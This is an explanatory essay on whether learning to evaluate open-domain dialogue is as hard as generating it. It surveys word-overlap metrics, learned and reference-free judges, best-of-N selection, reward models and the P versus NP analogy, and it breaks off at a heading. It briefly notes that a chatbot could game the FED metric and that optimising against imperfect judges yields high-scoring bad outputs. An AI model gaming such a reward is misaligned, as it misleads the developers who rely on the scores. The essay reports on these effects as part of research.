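# Is Learning to Judge Dialogue as Hard as Learning to Generate It?

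## The hypothesis and the terms needed to test it

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Some dialogue systems have a fixed job, such as booking a hotel room, and developers can score them by how often they complete it. Chatbots for open conversation have no such job, and a reply is good if people find it good. Their developers therefore need a way to produce replies and a way to tell good replies from bad ones without asking a person every time.

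In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) found that the automatic scores then used to evaluate dialogue systems barely tracked human opinion. The obvious remedy was a program that learns from data to judge replies, but they suggested that building one might be as hard as building a program that produces replies.

If nobody can build a cheap and accurate automatic judge, every claim that one chatbot converses better than another will need human evaluation. People are the most reliable judges in general, according to the *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022), but they are also slow and expensive, and the experiments need careful design. The expense is the biggest problem during development, because a model has many adjustable settings. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*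 (2015) notes that nobody can run a user experiment for every combination. Four settings with five possible values each make 625 versions of a system. Collecting 100 replies from each version and having five people rate every reply would take 312,500 ratings.

People now judge dialogue on a larger scale than anyone did in 2016, but collecting their judgments still takes time. Arena (2026), a company that runs a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot replies, reported more than 82 million votes in June 2026. A month later, it added automatic scores to its leaderboards so that new models would have a rating while the human votes come in.

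### Generators, evaluators and two kinds of agreement

Suppose one friend asks another what to do tonight, and the other suggests seeing a film. A *generator* is a system that takes these two remarks and produces the next one, such as "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" An *evaluator*, or judge, takes the two remarks and that reply and returns a score, such as 4 out of 5. Some evaluators instead take two candidate replies and return a preference. The score or preference should match the one people would give.

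Many evaluators also receive a *reference reply*, a reply known to be good and usually written by a person. In the example, which comes from Liu and colleagues, the reference reply to the suggestion of a film is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A *reference-free* evaluator uses only the conversation and the candidate reply.

To find out whether an evaluator is any good, researchers compare its scores with human scores, and they can do so at two levels. *Reply-level correlation* measures how closely the two sets of scores agree over single replies. For *system-level correlation* one first averages the scores of each dialogue system and then compares the averages. The results can be very different, as an invented case with three systems and two replies from each makes plain:

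| System | Human scores | Human average | Evaluator's scores | Evaluator's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 and 3 | 4 | 3 and 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 and 2 | 3 | 2 and 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 and 1 | 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 |

The system-level correlation here is 1 because the evaluator's errors cancel when its scores are averaged for each system. But the correlation over the six individual replies is −0.2, and within each system the evaluator gives the higher score to the reply that people liked less.

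Real judges show a milder version of this effect. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five large language models compare 4,000 pairs of chatbot replies on which a member of the public had already voted. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed only weakly with the individual votes, with a kappa of 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet when Han and Kim ranked the nine chatbots by its verdicts, only two of the 36 pairs of chatbots came out in a different order from the human ranking. Averaging over many verdicts doesn't help every judge, because it cancels random errors but not a consistent preference for the wrong thing. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and put 15 of the 36 pairs in the other order.

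A high system-level correlation may also be of no help to a developer, who usually wants to know which of two similar versions is better. According to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which is about evaluating search engines, comparing systems of very unequal quality yields a high correlation even if the judge cannot separate the best ones.

### Why good replies are hard to score

In the film example, the reference reply turns down the suggestion and the generated reply accepts it. Both are fine replies, but they share no words and have different meanings.

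This is the main difficulty in scoring dialogue, and researchers often call it the one-to-many problem. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with an emergency call. The caller reports a break-in, and in the reference reply the operator asks when it happened. The operator could equally well ask whether anyone is hurt or whether the burglar is still in the house, or promise to send someone.

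Translation leaves much less freedom, since the source text fixes what the translation has to mean, and it was for translation that researchers devised BLEU, the best known of the automatic scores. BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length n it takes the precision Pₙ, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It then combines the precisions up to some maximum length N:

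BLEU-N = b · exp(Σ βₙ log Pₙ)

The weights βₙ are usually equal, which makes the second factor a geometric mean of the precisions. This mean is zero if any precision is zero. The factor b penalizes candidates shorter than the reference.

The sensible reply about the Turing film has nine words, none of which occurs in the reference, so P₁ is 0/9 and BLEU is zero. The nonsensical reply "Nah, let's hate that active stuff" has six words, all of which occur in the reference, so P₁ is 1. One of its five word pairs, "hate that", also occurs there, so P₂ is 0.2. After the penalty for shortness, its BLEU-2 score is about 0.27, well above the sensible reply's score.

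Researchers knew of the weakness before 2016. *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* (2015), which introduced a large collection of technical-support chats, objects that BLEU gives a very low score to reasonable replies that share no words with the reference. *MPCEval* (2026), a benchmark for conversations among several people, similarly objects that this type of score assumes there is one correct reply. The field lacked a measurement of how much damage that assumption does.

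### The 2016 experiment

Liu and colleagues took conversations from two sources, casual exchanges on Twitter and technical chats in the Ubuntu corpus. From each source they used 20 contexts (the conversation so far), with five replies to each. A human wrote one reply, a neural network generated another, and retrieval systems picked two from existing remarks. The fifth was drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. This gave 100 replies per source, ranging from irrelevant to good.

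Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the conversation. The researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest, then correlated the remaining ratings with each automatic score. They tested BLEU, two other word-overlap scores, and three scores based on word embeddings. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. An embedding-based score can therefore give credit for a related word where BLEU requires the same word. The simplest of the three, the embedding average, takes the mean of the lists for all words in a reply and compares it with the mean for the reference.

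These are the reply-level results, as Spearman correlations, which compare how two sets of scores order the replies:

| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU-1 | 0.167 | −0.026 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.358 | 0.038 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.342 | 0.122 |
| Embedding average | 0.226 | −0.139 |
| Greedy matching (embeddings) | 0.212 | 0.053 |
| Vector extrema (embeddings) | 0.210 | 0.092 |
| One half of the raters against the other half | 0.948 | 0.955 |

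With 100 replies, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The correlations for BLEU-2 and the embedding scores reach that threshold on Twitter, though they are far below the human figure, and no metric reaches the threshold on Ubuntu.

Even the modest Twitter correlations overstate how well BLEU tracks human ratings. BLEU-4 was nearly zero for all but four replies, and it correlated with the ratings only because a smoothing constant let shorter matches slightly affect the score. When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and common function words, which hardly alter what a reply means, the correlation for BLEU-2 fell from 0.358 to 0.203. Replies much longer or shorter than the reference also got markedly lower BLEU scores, though their human ratings hardly differed.

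The embedding scores failed differently. In one Twitter exchange, a user who has never felt sadder asks whether the other person really wants to hear the story. People gave a low rating to the proposed reply, "i'm just so happy for you" with seven exclamation marks, but its embedding scores were high, probably because "happy" lies close to "welcome", a word in the reference. Liu and colleagues concluded that these scores measure little more than whether a reply is on topic.

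The figure of about 0.95 compares the pooled ratings of two halves of the raters, roughly a dozen people each. Individual raters agreed much less, with a median kappa of about 0.55. The choice of replies also made agreement easier, since almost anyone can tell a random remark from a sensible one. The same wide range of quality should have helped the automatic scores too, but they still did badly.

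The study was small, with 200 replies in all, and its raters came from a single department. The data also contained a pre-processing artefact, a token that marked the speaker. In later slides, *The Problem(s) with Neural Chatbots*, Lowe presents the correlations again with this token removed and still calls word-overlap scores a poor substitute for human evaluation.

Liu and colleagues had raised another possible explanation, that one reference reply per context might be too few. Gupta and colleagues tested this by paying people to write four more replies for each context in a test set of everyday conversations, then scoring each candidate against the closest reference. BLEU-2's reply-level correlation with human ratings was 0.025 with one reference and 0.208 with five. With a single reference, replies written by people got a lower BLEU-2 score than those of three of the four machines, but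 with several references they scored well above the machines' replies. The shortage of references was therefore a real part of the problem, but not all of it, since no score that Gupta and colleagues tested reached a correlation of 0.3 and the gains levelled off at around eight references.

### The hypothesis

All the scores in the 2016 study compare a candidate with a reference and ignore the conversation. Liu and colleagues proposed two designs for an evaluator that would take the conversation into account and learn its standards from data. The first is a model that learns to tell human replies from machine replies. Kannan and Vinyals (2017) built one in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*. It was right more than 60% of the time, but they had no evidence that a chatbot able to fool it would please people more. The second is a model that learns from human ratings to predict the rating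 a new reply would get. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) built one, called ADEM, in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*.

At the end of their discussion, Liu and colleagues wrote that we must consider the hypothesis that learning models that judge dialogue is "no easier than solving the problem of dialogue response generation". If that is true, they wrote, "we must concede and always use human evaluations", alongside automatic scores that only roughly approximate human judgement.

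They gave no argument for the hypothesis, and their experiment is not evidence for it. BLEU and the embedding scores were not trained on human ratings, so their failure doesn't show how well an evaluator trained on such ratings would do. "No easier" also means that judging could be either as hard as generating or harder. The conclusion about human evaluation is conditional on the hypothesis, and whether it would follow if the hypothesis were true is a separate question.

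### Three senses of "as hard"

Calling one task as hard as another can mean that it takes as much data to learn, takes as much computation to carry out, or requires as much understanding of conversation. Liu and colleagues did not say which they meant.

Their phrase about learning "from data" points to the first. A generator learns from recorded conversations, which are plentiful. The Ubuntu corpus alone holds about a million. An evaluator that predicts ratings needs people to rate replies. In the 2016 study, the 23 volunteers whose answers counted gave about 4,600 ratings, which covered just 200 replies. An evaluator that tells human from machine doesn't need ratings, because every human remark in the recorded conversations serves as an example and a generator can supply the machine examples. The answer to the question about data could therefore depend on the kind of evaluator.

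Computation is the amount of calculation a task takes once the system has learned. An evaluator only has to process one reply to score it, but it has to process many to find a good one by scoring candidates. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible strings of ten words. In *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016) study an intermediate task, in which a system sees a conversation and picks the remark that really came next from a short list. They consider this easier than generating a reply, but note that the task becomes identical to generation as the list grows to include every possible reply.

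The third sense concerns what a system must understand. To rate the reply about the Turing film, a judge must recognise that "oh sure" accepts the suggestion, that a film which is "out" is one the friends can go and see, and that somebody might well make a film about Turing. A generator that wrote the reply on purpose would need the same knowledge. In *How To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Parthasarathi, Pineau and Chandar (2020) call the search for a dialogue metric "AI-Complete", a term for problems that would take a general artificial intelligence to solve, and add that a perfect metric would itself be an AI system. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) makes the more cautious claim that a full evaluation has many of the difficulties of the task itself. Both papers base these claims on what judging seems to require, without measuring it.

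The answers can differ. An evaluator built from a large language model pretrained on a vast amount of text might need few or no ratings and little computation for each reply, yet still rely on everything the model knows about conversation. Judging would then be easier than generating in terms of data and computation, but just as hard in terms of understanding.

People who have taken up the hypothesis since 2016 hold three positions. Some think judging is as hard as generating, because a judge that could recognise every good reply would already have what a generator needs. Others think judging is easier, because people and machines can often recognise a good answer they could not have produced. A third group thinks judging can be harder, because a generator needs to produce only one good reply, while a judge must assess any reply it receives.

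## The case that judging is as hard as generating

The argument that a perfect judge would already have what a generator needs also works in reverse, because a generator assigns a probability to each reply and a judge could use those probabilities as scores. If each can be converted into the other, building a good judge of dialogue requires solving the problem of generating it.

### From judge to generator

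Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, start from the fact that a reference-free evaluator and a generator take the same input. For dialogue, let x be the conversation and y a reply. The evaluator is a function M(x, y) that returns a number, and one can turn it into a generator g by taking the reply with the highest number:

g(x) = arg max M(x, y), taken over all possible replies y

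This doesn't work for an evaluator that needs a reference reply, because no reference exists when a chatbot has to answer.

Searching all possible texts is infeasible, so Deutsch and colleagues used a different shortcut for each of three metrics. Prism-src scores a translation by the average log-probability that a translation model gives its words. For this metric, they used beam search, which builds a text word by word and keeps only the few most probable beginnings at each step. QuestEval scores a summary by whether questions about it and about the source document get matching answers from both. For this metric, they built a summary by repeatedly adding the document sentence that raised the score most. COMET-QE is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. Here they generated candidates with an ordinary translation system and kept the one with the highest COMET-QE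 score.

All three shortcuts produced texts that outscored every competing system. In German-to-English translation, the best COMET-QE score among the systems entered in a 2019 competition was 0.347, and reranking reached 0.478, 38% higher. But when Deutsch and colleagues scored the same texts with metrics that use a human reference, many were average or worse. Human translations also scored low on the reference-free metrics. Only one German-to-English system had a lower Prism-src score than the human translations.

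Prism-src can score a wrong translation above a correct one. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a bad *Kater*, a word that means both "hangover" and "tomcat". The human translation, which uses "hangover", scored −1.6. The translation found by the search, which says that he has "only one powerful cat", scored a better −0.4.

Deutsch and colleagues then took each metric's highest-scoring output and measured how closely other systems' outputs resembled it. The correlation between this resemblance and the metric's scores, averaged over the language pairs, was 0.95 for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE. Scoring a system with one of these metrics is therefore much like comparing its output with what the metric's underlying model would have generated. If the system's output is better than that text, the improvement may lower its score. This is the strongest reason to think that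 a judge has to be as good as the generators it assesses.

The evidence has gaps. Deutsch and colleagues did not ask people to rate the optimised texts, because a fair comparison would have required rating all the other systems again. For summaries, they relied partly on ROUGE, which counts shared words and so has much the same weakness as BLEU. They also did not run experiments on dialogue.

### What the search costs

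The formula for g(x) doesn't account for how long it takes to find the best reply. Suppose a perfect judge checks a chatbot's replies one at a time. If one reply in 100 is good, the judge will find a good one after 100 draws on average, and 299 draws give a 95% chance of at least one, which is practical. If only one in a billion is good, it will take a billion draws on average, and a chatbot that produces 100 replies a second will need an average of 116 days to answer a single remark. Even a perfect judge doesn't provide a usable generator when good replies are this rare.

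Most judges are imperfect, and most replies are neither simply good nor simply bad. A standard way to model this is to assume that quality and the judge's score both follow a normal distribution, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is r. Quality is then r times the score plus noise that has nothing to do with the score. Best-of-N selection picks the reply with the highest of N scores. The noise still averages zero for that reply, so

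expected quality of the chosen reply = r × (expected maximum of N standard normal draws)

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give this proof and describe r as an exchange rate between computation and capability. The gains below are in standard deviations of the generator's own quality:

| Replies drawn (N) | Perfect judge (r = 1) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
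| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.65 |

Even with a perfect judge, going from 100 draws to 1,000 adds only 0.73 standard deviations. A one-in-a-billion reply lies about six standard deviations above the average, far above anything in the table. An imperfect judge needs many more draws. With r = 0.5, it takes roughly 570 to match what a perfect judge gets from ten. For very large N, the number of draws needed to match a perfect judge with N draws grows as N to the power 1/r², but this formula greatly overestimates the number at N = 10, where it gives 10,000.

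Real judges can do better or worse than the normal model predicts. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's tests, where the task was to write small programs, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 chose from 4,096 candidates, and its choices were only 32% as good as a perfect judge's. But language-model judges of code with a correlation of only about 0.12 reached 74% when choosing from 32 candidates. Correlation measures agreement across all the candidates, while selection depends on agreement among those with the highest scores. In a smaller test, a judge that only counted program symbols chose worse as the search went past about 512 candidates, where the quality of its choices had peaked. The normal model cannot produce this decline.

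### From generator to judge

The cleanest conversion in the other direction concerns a judge that tells human replies from machine replies. Let p be the probability that a person would write a given reply in a given conversation, and q the probability that the machine would. If half of the replies come from people and half from the machine, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this one is human:

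D = p / (p + q)

No detector can do better than one that returns D. Take the question "Are you going to Matt's party on Sunday?", with invented probabilities for three replies:

| Reply | People (p) | Machine (q) | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Ya | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.83 |
| Only if Anna leaves her drums at home | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 | 0.99 |

Filling in the last column requires both of the columns before it. A system that knew the column for people could draw its replies from that column, which would make it a generator that nobody could tell from a person.

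Anyone with the exact detector can also turn it back into a generator. Since D/(1 − D) equals p/q, they can draw replies from the machine and use this ratio to decide how often to keep each one. If the reply about the drums has the highest ratio, at 100, they keep it every time it appears, "Ya" one time in 20 and "Yes" one time in 300. The remaining replies occur exactly as often as people write them. This again requires a search, with an average of 100 draws for each reply kept, and it can never recover a human reply that the machine has no chance of producing.

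In this sense a perfect detector and a perfect imitator of people are equivalent. Real detectors can work with much less knowledge of conversation, because D depends only on the ratio of p to q. If a machine's replies were always three words long and people's never were, a detector could tell them apart by word count alone.

Kannan and Vinyals trained a detector to separate human email replies from those of Google's Smart Reply system. Its success somewhat surprised them, since it was no more powerful than the generator. But it relied heavily on length and gave high scores to long replies even when they were incoherent. Among replies of equal length, its ranking was almost uncorrelated with the generator's own probabilities (−0.02). It ranked "Ya" above "Yes" and never ranked "Thank you" among its top replies, which makes sense for a detector trained against a system that overuses stock phrases.

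Sounding human is also different from being good. *Data Distillation for Controlling Specificity in Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2017) tested a chatbot trained on film subtitles. When the chatbot sampled each word from its predicted probabilities, a detector mistook its replies for human ones 38% of the time, compared with 4% when it always chose the most probable word. Yet the sampled replies were often incoherent or irrelevant. A second detector, used to tell the chatbot's replies from remarks picked at random, was right 64% of the time for the sampled replies and 94% of the time for the most-probable-word replies.

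The formula explains why a sensible reply can score so low. A chatbot that always answers "Yes" has q = 1 for that reply. Even if 5% of people would say the same, D is 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05. The detector correctly rates the reply as probably machine-generated, but that doesn't make it a bad reply. If a machine matched people exactly, p would equal q everywhere, and the perfect detector would return 0.5 for every reply, regardless of quality.

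Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) nevertheless revive the idea in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. They train a judge to measure the difference between two generators, and use it to steer a model towards a target whose behaviour is already known to be desirable. The choice of target supplies the standard of quality that a human-or-machine detector lacks.

### A generator's own probabilities as a score

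A simpler approach is to leave out q and treat a generator's probabilities as a measure of quality. The best-known evidence for this in dialogue comes from *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, in which Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) presented Google's chatbot Meena. They trained many versions of Meena and measured each one's perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in human conversations, so lower is better. They also asked people whether each version's replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in these human scores when people chatted freely with the chatbot, and 94% on a fixed set of conversations.

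That is a remarkable result for a score that needs no human ratings, but it concerns whole systems, and all the versions learned from the same data and chose their replies in the same way. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, so we can't use it to judge a particular new reply.

For single replies, the same model's probabilities could be badly misleading. Adiwardana and colleagues asked it, "Why do you like the ocean?" Beam search, which looks for the most probable replies, returned "Why don't you like the ocean?", with a log-probability score of −1.70, followed by many variations on not liking the ocean but loving it. A randomly sampled reply about the beach and open water was much better but scored −12.98.

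Even so, Meena used probability to choose its replies, drawing 20 at random and keeping the most probable one. This works because a small random sample is unlikely to contain the dull replies that a thorough search would find. Probability is therefore a useful judge of a small sample but becomes harmful when the search covers nearly all possible replies.

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) uses a generator's probabilities less directly. Its metric, FED, scores a reply by how likely the chatbot DialoGPT is to follow it with certain user remarks. To judge whether a reply is interesting, for instance, FED adds up the log-probabilities of remarks such as "Wow! Very interesting" and subtracts those of remarks such as "That's really boring". It needs no reference reply and no human ratings for training.

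The best version of FED had an overall correlation with human ratings of 0.209 for single replies and 0.443 for whole conversations. A single annotator's rating of a reply correlated at 0.82 with the average of the others. FED was better at judging whether a reply was interesting (0.408) than whether it was relevant (0.152). Mehri and Eskenazi suggest this is because DialoGPT learned from Reddit, where people are more likely to remark that something is interesting than that it is understandable or consistent. They add that a chatbot could game the metric and that it doesn't replace human evaluation. *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood* (2022) simplifies FED's score to the likelihood of a fixed set of remarks.

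Under the normal model, using a judge with FED's reply-level correlation to pick the best of 100 replies would gain about half a standard deviation, slightly less than a perfect judge would gain by picking the better of two. FED may have been a weak judge partly because it relies on DialoGPT, a weak generator. In the longer conversations that Adiwardana and colleagues tested, DialoGPT scored 48% for sense and specificity, against 86% for people. DialoGPT had reportedly matched or beaten people at writing replies, but that test used single exchanges, so FED's result does not prove that a good generator can be a poor judge.

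#### Rewards recovered from language models

Later work gives the conversion a mathematical basis. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, treat the text that a language model learns from as the work of experts pursuing some unknown goal, and ask what reward would explain the experts' choices. They prove that ordinary training to predict the next word already solves a version of this problem. The reward it yields for a whole reply is

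reward = α · log P(reply | conversation) + a term that depends only on the conversation

Here α is a positive constant. The last term is the same for any two replies to the same conversation, so the more probable reply has the higher reward. The proof also bounds how far the model's preferences can be from the true ones, and this bound shrinks as the model's probabilities get closer to the experts'. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves a similar equivalence for fine-tuning on example answers.

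If this held for dialogue, learning to generate would amount to learning to judge. The result depends on the assumption about experts, which the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states as a requirement that the training data consist of nearly optimal demonstrations. The proof assumes that experts choose better replies more often, which makes the most probable reply the best one. People chatting online don't choose replies this way, and they often write "I don't know" because it fits almost anywhere.

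The method still did well in tests. With a seven-billion-parameter model, it picked the better of two answers 70.2% of the time on RM-Bench, a benchmark for models that judge answers. The best of four specially trained judges scored 70.1%, and the same model without the method scored 64.6% when asked whether an answer was correct. The recovered reward scored 84.7% on chat, well ahead of the trained judges, but only 56.7% on mathematics, where guessing gives 50%. The model had already been tuned to follow instructions, so its probabilities reflected more than what people commonly write. That makes the assumption about experts more plausible than it would be for a chatbot trained on Reddit.

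Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, tried rewarding a model for the probability of its own words in open-ended writing. A model earns the highest expected reward by always picking the most probable word, so training pushed the text towards stock phrases. Their remedy adds the logarithm of a ratio, which is the word's probability under a model fine-tuned on good writing divided by its probability under the same model before fine-tuning. A word then earns extra reward if the fine-tuning made it more probable. On literature and the arts, one model's score fell from 70.6 to 69.6 with the plain reward and rose to 74.2 with the corrected one, although these scores came from another language model, not people. The remedy resembles the detector's p/q, with good writing in place of human writing.

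### Imperfect judges and limited search

Deutsch and colleagues showed that every reference-free judge defines a generator, but their experiments suggest that the generator is often poor. Scores from Prism-src and COMET-QE agreed well with human ratings of real translation systems, yet searching for the highest-scoring text produced mediocre results. A search over all possible texts will find whatever mistakes a judge makes, such as the powerful cat, but those mistakes may never come up when the judge only compares the outputs of existing systems.

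Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, ask why a model that can score translations reliably shouldn't also be used to translate. They scored the systems from the 2019 competition with the probabilities of a single large translation model. Its rankings agreed with human ratings about as well as BLEU's did, although only BLEU used reference translations. Yet for most languages the model's own translations were middling or worse, at least as measured by BLEU. So a translation model can rank systems that translate better than it does. But models that translated better were generally better judges too, which gives some support to the argument that judging is as hard as generating.

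Deutsch and colleagues reply that the metric is still biased, because its scores so closely follow resemblance to its own output. They accept that Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that this bias distorted the rankings. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, a survey by Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), discusses both papers and leaves the question open. The results are compatible if the bias is real but small compared with the differences between the competing systems. The bias would then do the most harm when the systems are close in quality, or when all of them are much better than the judge.

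Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They used a generator as a judge, scoring each answer by how much its probability under the model had risen since the start of training. The task was to find a route through a network of points that visits every point once and returns to the start. After training, the model told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on networks it had not seen, but it never produced a correct route when asked for one.

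This is possible because judging depends on relative probabilities and generating on absolute ones. Suppose training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a trillion to one in 100 billion and leaves the probabilities of incorrect routes unchanged. The judge can now easily tell the correct route from the incorrect ones, since it is ten times as probable as before, but the generator would still need 100 billion draws on average to find it. Razin and colleagues prove that such a judge can be perfect even if training has raised the total probability of correct answers by no more than a constant factor.

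Their proof applies to any task where each answer is either correct or incorrect, but replies in conversation don't divide that cleanly. They also found that judges whose scores are built from a generator's probabilities rely heavily on exact wording, so training one to give a reply a higher score can lower its score for a paraphrase. This is a serious weakness in dialogue, where people can say the same thing in many ways. A judge that uses the same network but has a separate output for the score generally handled paraphrases better, and it doesn't need to be able to write replies.

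## The case that judging is easier

People who think judging is easier point out that a judge has one reply to check, while a generator has to find a good one among an enormous number of possible replies. If judging is easier, a developer could build a reliable judge before anyone has built a good chatbot, and then use it to improve chatbots.

### Checking one candidate

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) based a research programme on this difference in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Users give feedback on what a system does, and a *reward model* learns from that feedback to predict what they will approve of. The system is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. In dialogue, the reward model is the evaluator and the system is the generator. Because users never have to demonstrate the right behaviour, they could train a system to do things they can't do themselves.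 In Go, for instance, they could report only who won, and the training process would determine which moves were responsible.

This only works if judging outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues assume this is true of many tasks, but they present it as an intuition, not a finding. By "easier" they mean that judging takes less labour or fewer insights, though they add that it could also mean less computation. They give yes-or-no questions as an exception, because anyone who can recognise which of the two answers is right can also give it. Judging is again easier than answering if the user also wants an explanation, because a good explanation is harder to write than to assess.

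The same intuition underlies *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), in which evaluators trained on easier problems still helped generators with harder ones.

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) argues in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Wei also gives examples where checking is no easier than doing the task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it.

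According to Wei, AI learns a task most easily when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the results track quality closely and can rank solutions. Dialogue meets only some of these conditions. A person can rate a reply in seconds, and a five-point scale ranks replies, but people disagree about which replies are good and can't rate millions of replies overnight. An automatic judge could rate that many, but the dispute is over whether its scores would track quality closely.

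The online essay *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to treating all hard-to-check tasks as one kind, and dialogue illustrates why. Testing whether a new diet is healthy is hard because it takes years, whereas judging a reply takes only seconds but is hard because there is no agreed standard.

Preparation can make checking easier. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition problem in mathematics. The nearest equivalent in dialogue is a reference reply, which works poorly because a conversation has many good replies. Dialogue is closer to Wei's example of naming a Dutch soccer player, where a list of famous players helps but may not include a correct answer. Gupta and colleagues collected extra reference replies, which helped BLEU-2, but a good reply could still be missing from the set.

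### The comparison with P and NP

Computer scientists have formalized the difference between finding a solution and checking one. Roughly, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Nobody has published a proof, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described the question as unsolved in late November 2026.

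Some computer scientists use examples from art to explain why they believe that P does not equal NP. When someone asked the theorist Steven Rudich why he believed this, he answered that he could recognise great music but not create it, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *P=NP and the Arts* (2005). Scott Aaronson similarly writes in *Reasons to believe* that if P equalled NP, "everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart".

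The formal question, however, only covers problems with an exact check. Nobody has written down rules that determine whether a reply is good, the way the rules of sudoku determine whether a solution is right. To get such a check for music, a commenter on the blog post who signed as "Boaz" suggests learning the circuit that Rudich uses to appreciate art. A fast algorithm for NP problems could then search for works that satisfy it.

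Dialogue divides into the same two steps, learning a judge and then searching for a reply that it scores highly. Once developers have a fast judging program, finding a reply of at most n words that scores above some threshold is an NP problem. If P equalled NP, they could solve it quickly. But the hypothesis that Liu and colleagues raised is about learning the judge, and the P versus NP question has no bearing on that.

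Even for the search, being easy to check doesn't imply that a problem is hard to solve, because every problem in P is also in NP. Aaronson (2008) writes in *Scott Aaronson's Feedback on Doron Zeilberger's Opinion 76, Dated Jan. 11, 2008* that checkability does not help explain why the hardest problems in NP are hard. A trained generator also doesn't search at random, because it gives sensible replies a high probability from the start. The judge's advantage is therefore large only when good replies are rare. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) suggests that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits that would follow if P equalled NP.

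The formal definitions also guarantee that checking is never harder than solving, because a checker can ignore the proposed solution and solve the problem itself. This method doesn't work for dialogue, because someone who has thought of a good reply must still decide whether a different reply is good too.

### Learning the judge first

Stronger evidence comes from experiments on learning. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from a puzzle about how developers train language models on human preferences. The data consist of pairs of answers, each labelled to show which one people preferred. Developers can train the generator on these pairs directly, by making the preferred answers more probable relative to the others. They can also train a reward model on the pairs first, then use its judgments of the generator's new answers to train the generator.

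The two-stage method usually works better, which is odd because the reward model learns about human preferences only from the original pairs, and the new answers contain no further human opinions. Passing data through a reward model can lose information about preferences but can't add any, according to a theorem called the data processing inequality.

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training produces the same generator with or without the extra stage. A generator's log-probabilities already give every answer a score. The result holds if the reward model can represent exactly the same scores and training always finds the best solution.

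In practice, Swamy and colleagues found that training a reward model first and then using it to train the generator worked better than training the generator directly on preference data. They trained models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using about 93,000 preference pairs. Both methods used the same pairs, starting model and training algorithm. In the two-stage method, the reward model ranked 25 summaries of each post, and the generator trained on the best and worst of them. GPT-4o judged the results and favoured the two-stage method, whose lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the amount of preference data varied. The two-stage method also did better on a measure based on how well the generator fitted the preference data, which didn't involve GPT-4o.

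They tested several possible reasons for the advantage. Nearly tripling the training set barely changed the results, which suggests that the extra answers weren't simply making training easier. The advantage also remained when all the pairs came from a single generator, so it doesn't seem to come from reward models being better at learning from varied data.

#### A simpler function

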